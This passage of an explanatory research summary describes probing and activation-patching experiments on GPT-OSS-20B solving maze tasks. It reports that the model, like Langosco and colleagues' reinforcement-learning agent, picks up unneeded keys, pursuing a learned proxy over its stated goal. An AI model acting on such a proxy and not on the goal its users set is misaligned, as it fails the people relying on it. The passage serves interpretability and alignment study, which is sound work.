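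Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests agent also collected useless keys, but its training had rewarded it for using keys to open chests, whereas GPT-OSS-20B got its goal from the prompt. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association in favor of the stated goal.

To see how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained a probe to identify each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The probe was right about 70 percent of the time. Its best guess for the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest mazes. Another probe correctly predicted the model's next move 66 percent of the time from activity recorded after the model had reasoned about the maze, compared with 42 percent from activity recorded before. The earlier activity was more informative for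 predicting exact sequences of five moves, but the probe was still right only 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing.

On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9 percent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. Some of these mistakes may therefore be sensible moves based on a wrong picture of the maze. But others would match the decoded map by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open area.

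Averaged over maze sizes, about 87 percent of moves were optimal in the real maze, a higher share than in the map decoded from the probe's single best guess about where the agent and the goal were. An observer who knew the goal and looked at the maze would therefore have predicted moves better than one who used that map. Allowing several possible locations raised the decoded map's share above the real maze's, but each added location also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal. Like counterfactual simulation, decoding the map requires running the model on the new input.

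The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by copying in activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing one layer at the positions they tested had no effect on the moves. The moves changed only when they altered all layers at once, either where the model processes the maze or just before it outputs a move. The probes found information about the goal's location, but these experiments do not show that the model used the particular representations the probes read.

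The behavioral tests revealed the model's attraction to keys. The probes could not have done so because they had no category for a key, though they did add a possible explanation for some mistakes. Even a probe that could locate keys would not be enough to explain the attraction, since the model has to keep track of a key whether the key is a goal or an obstacle. Researchers would have to find activity that makes the model favor the path with the key, then suppress it and check that the model stops favoring that path but still collects a key when it needs to open a door.
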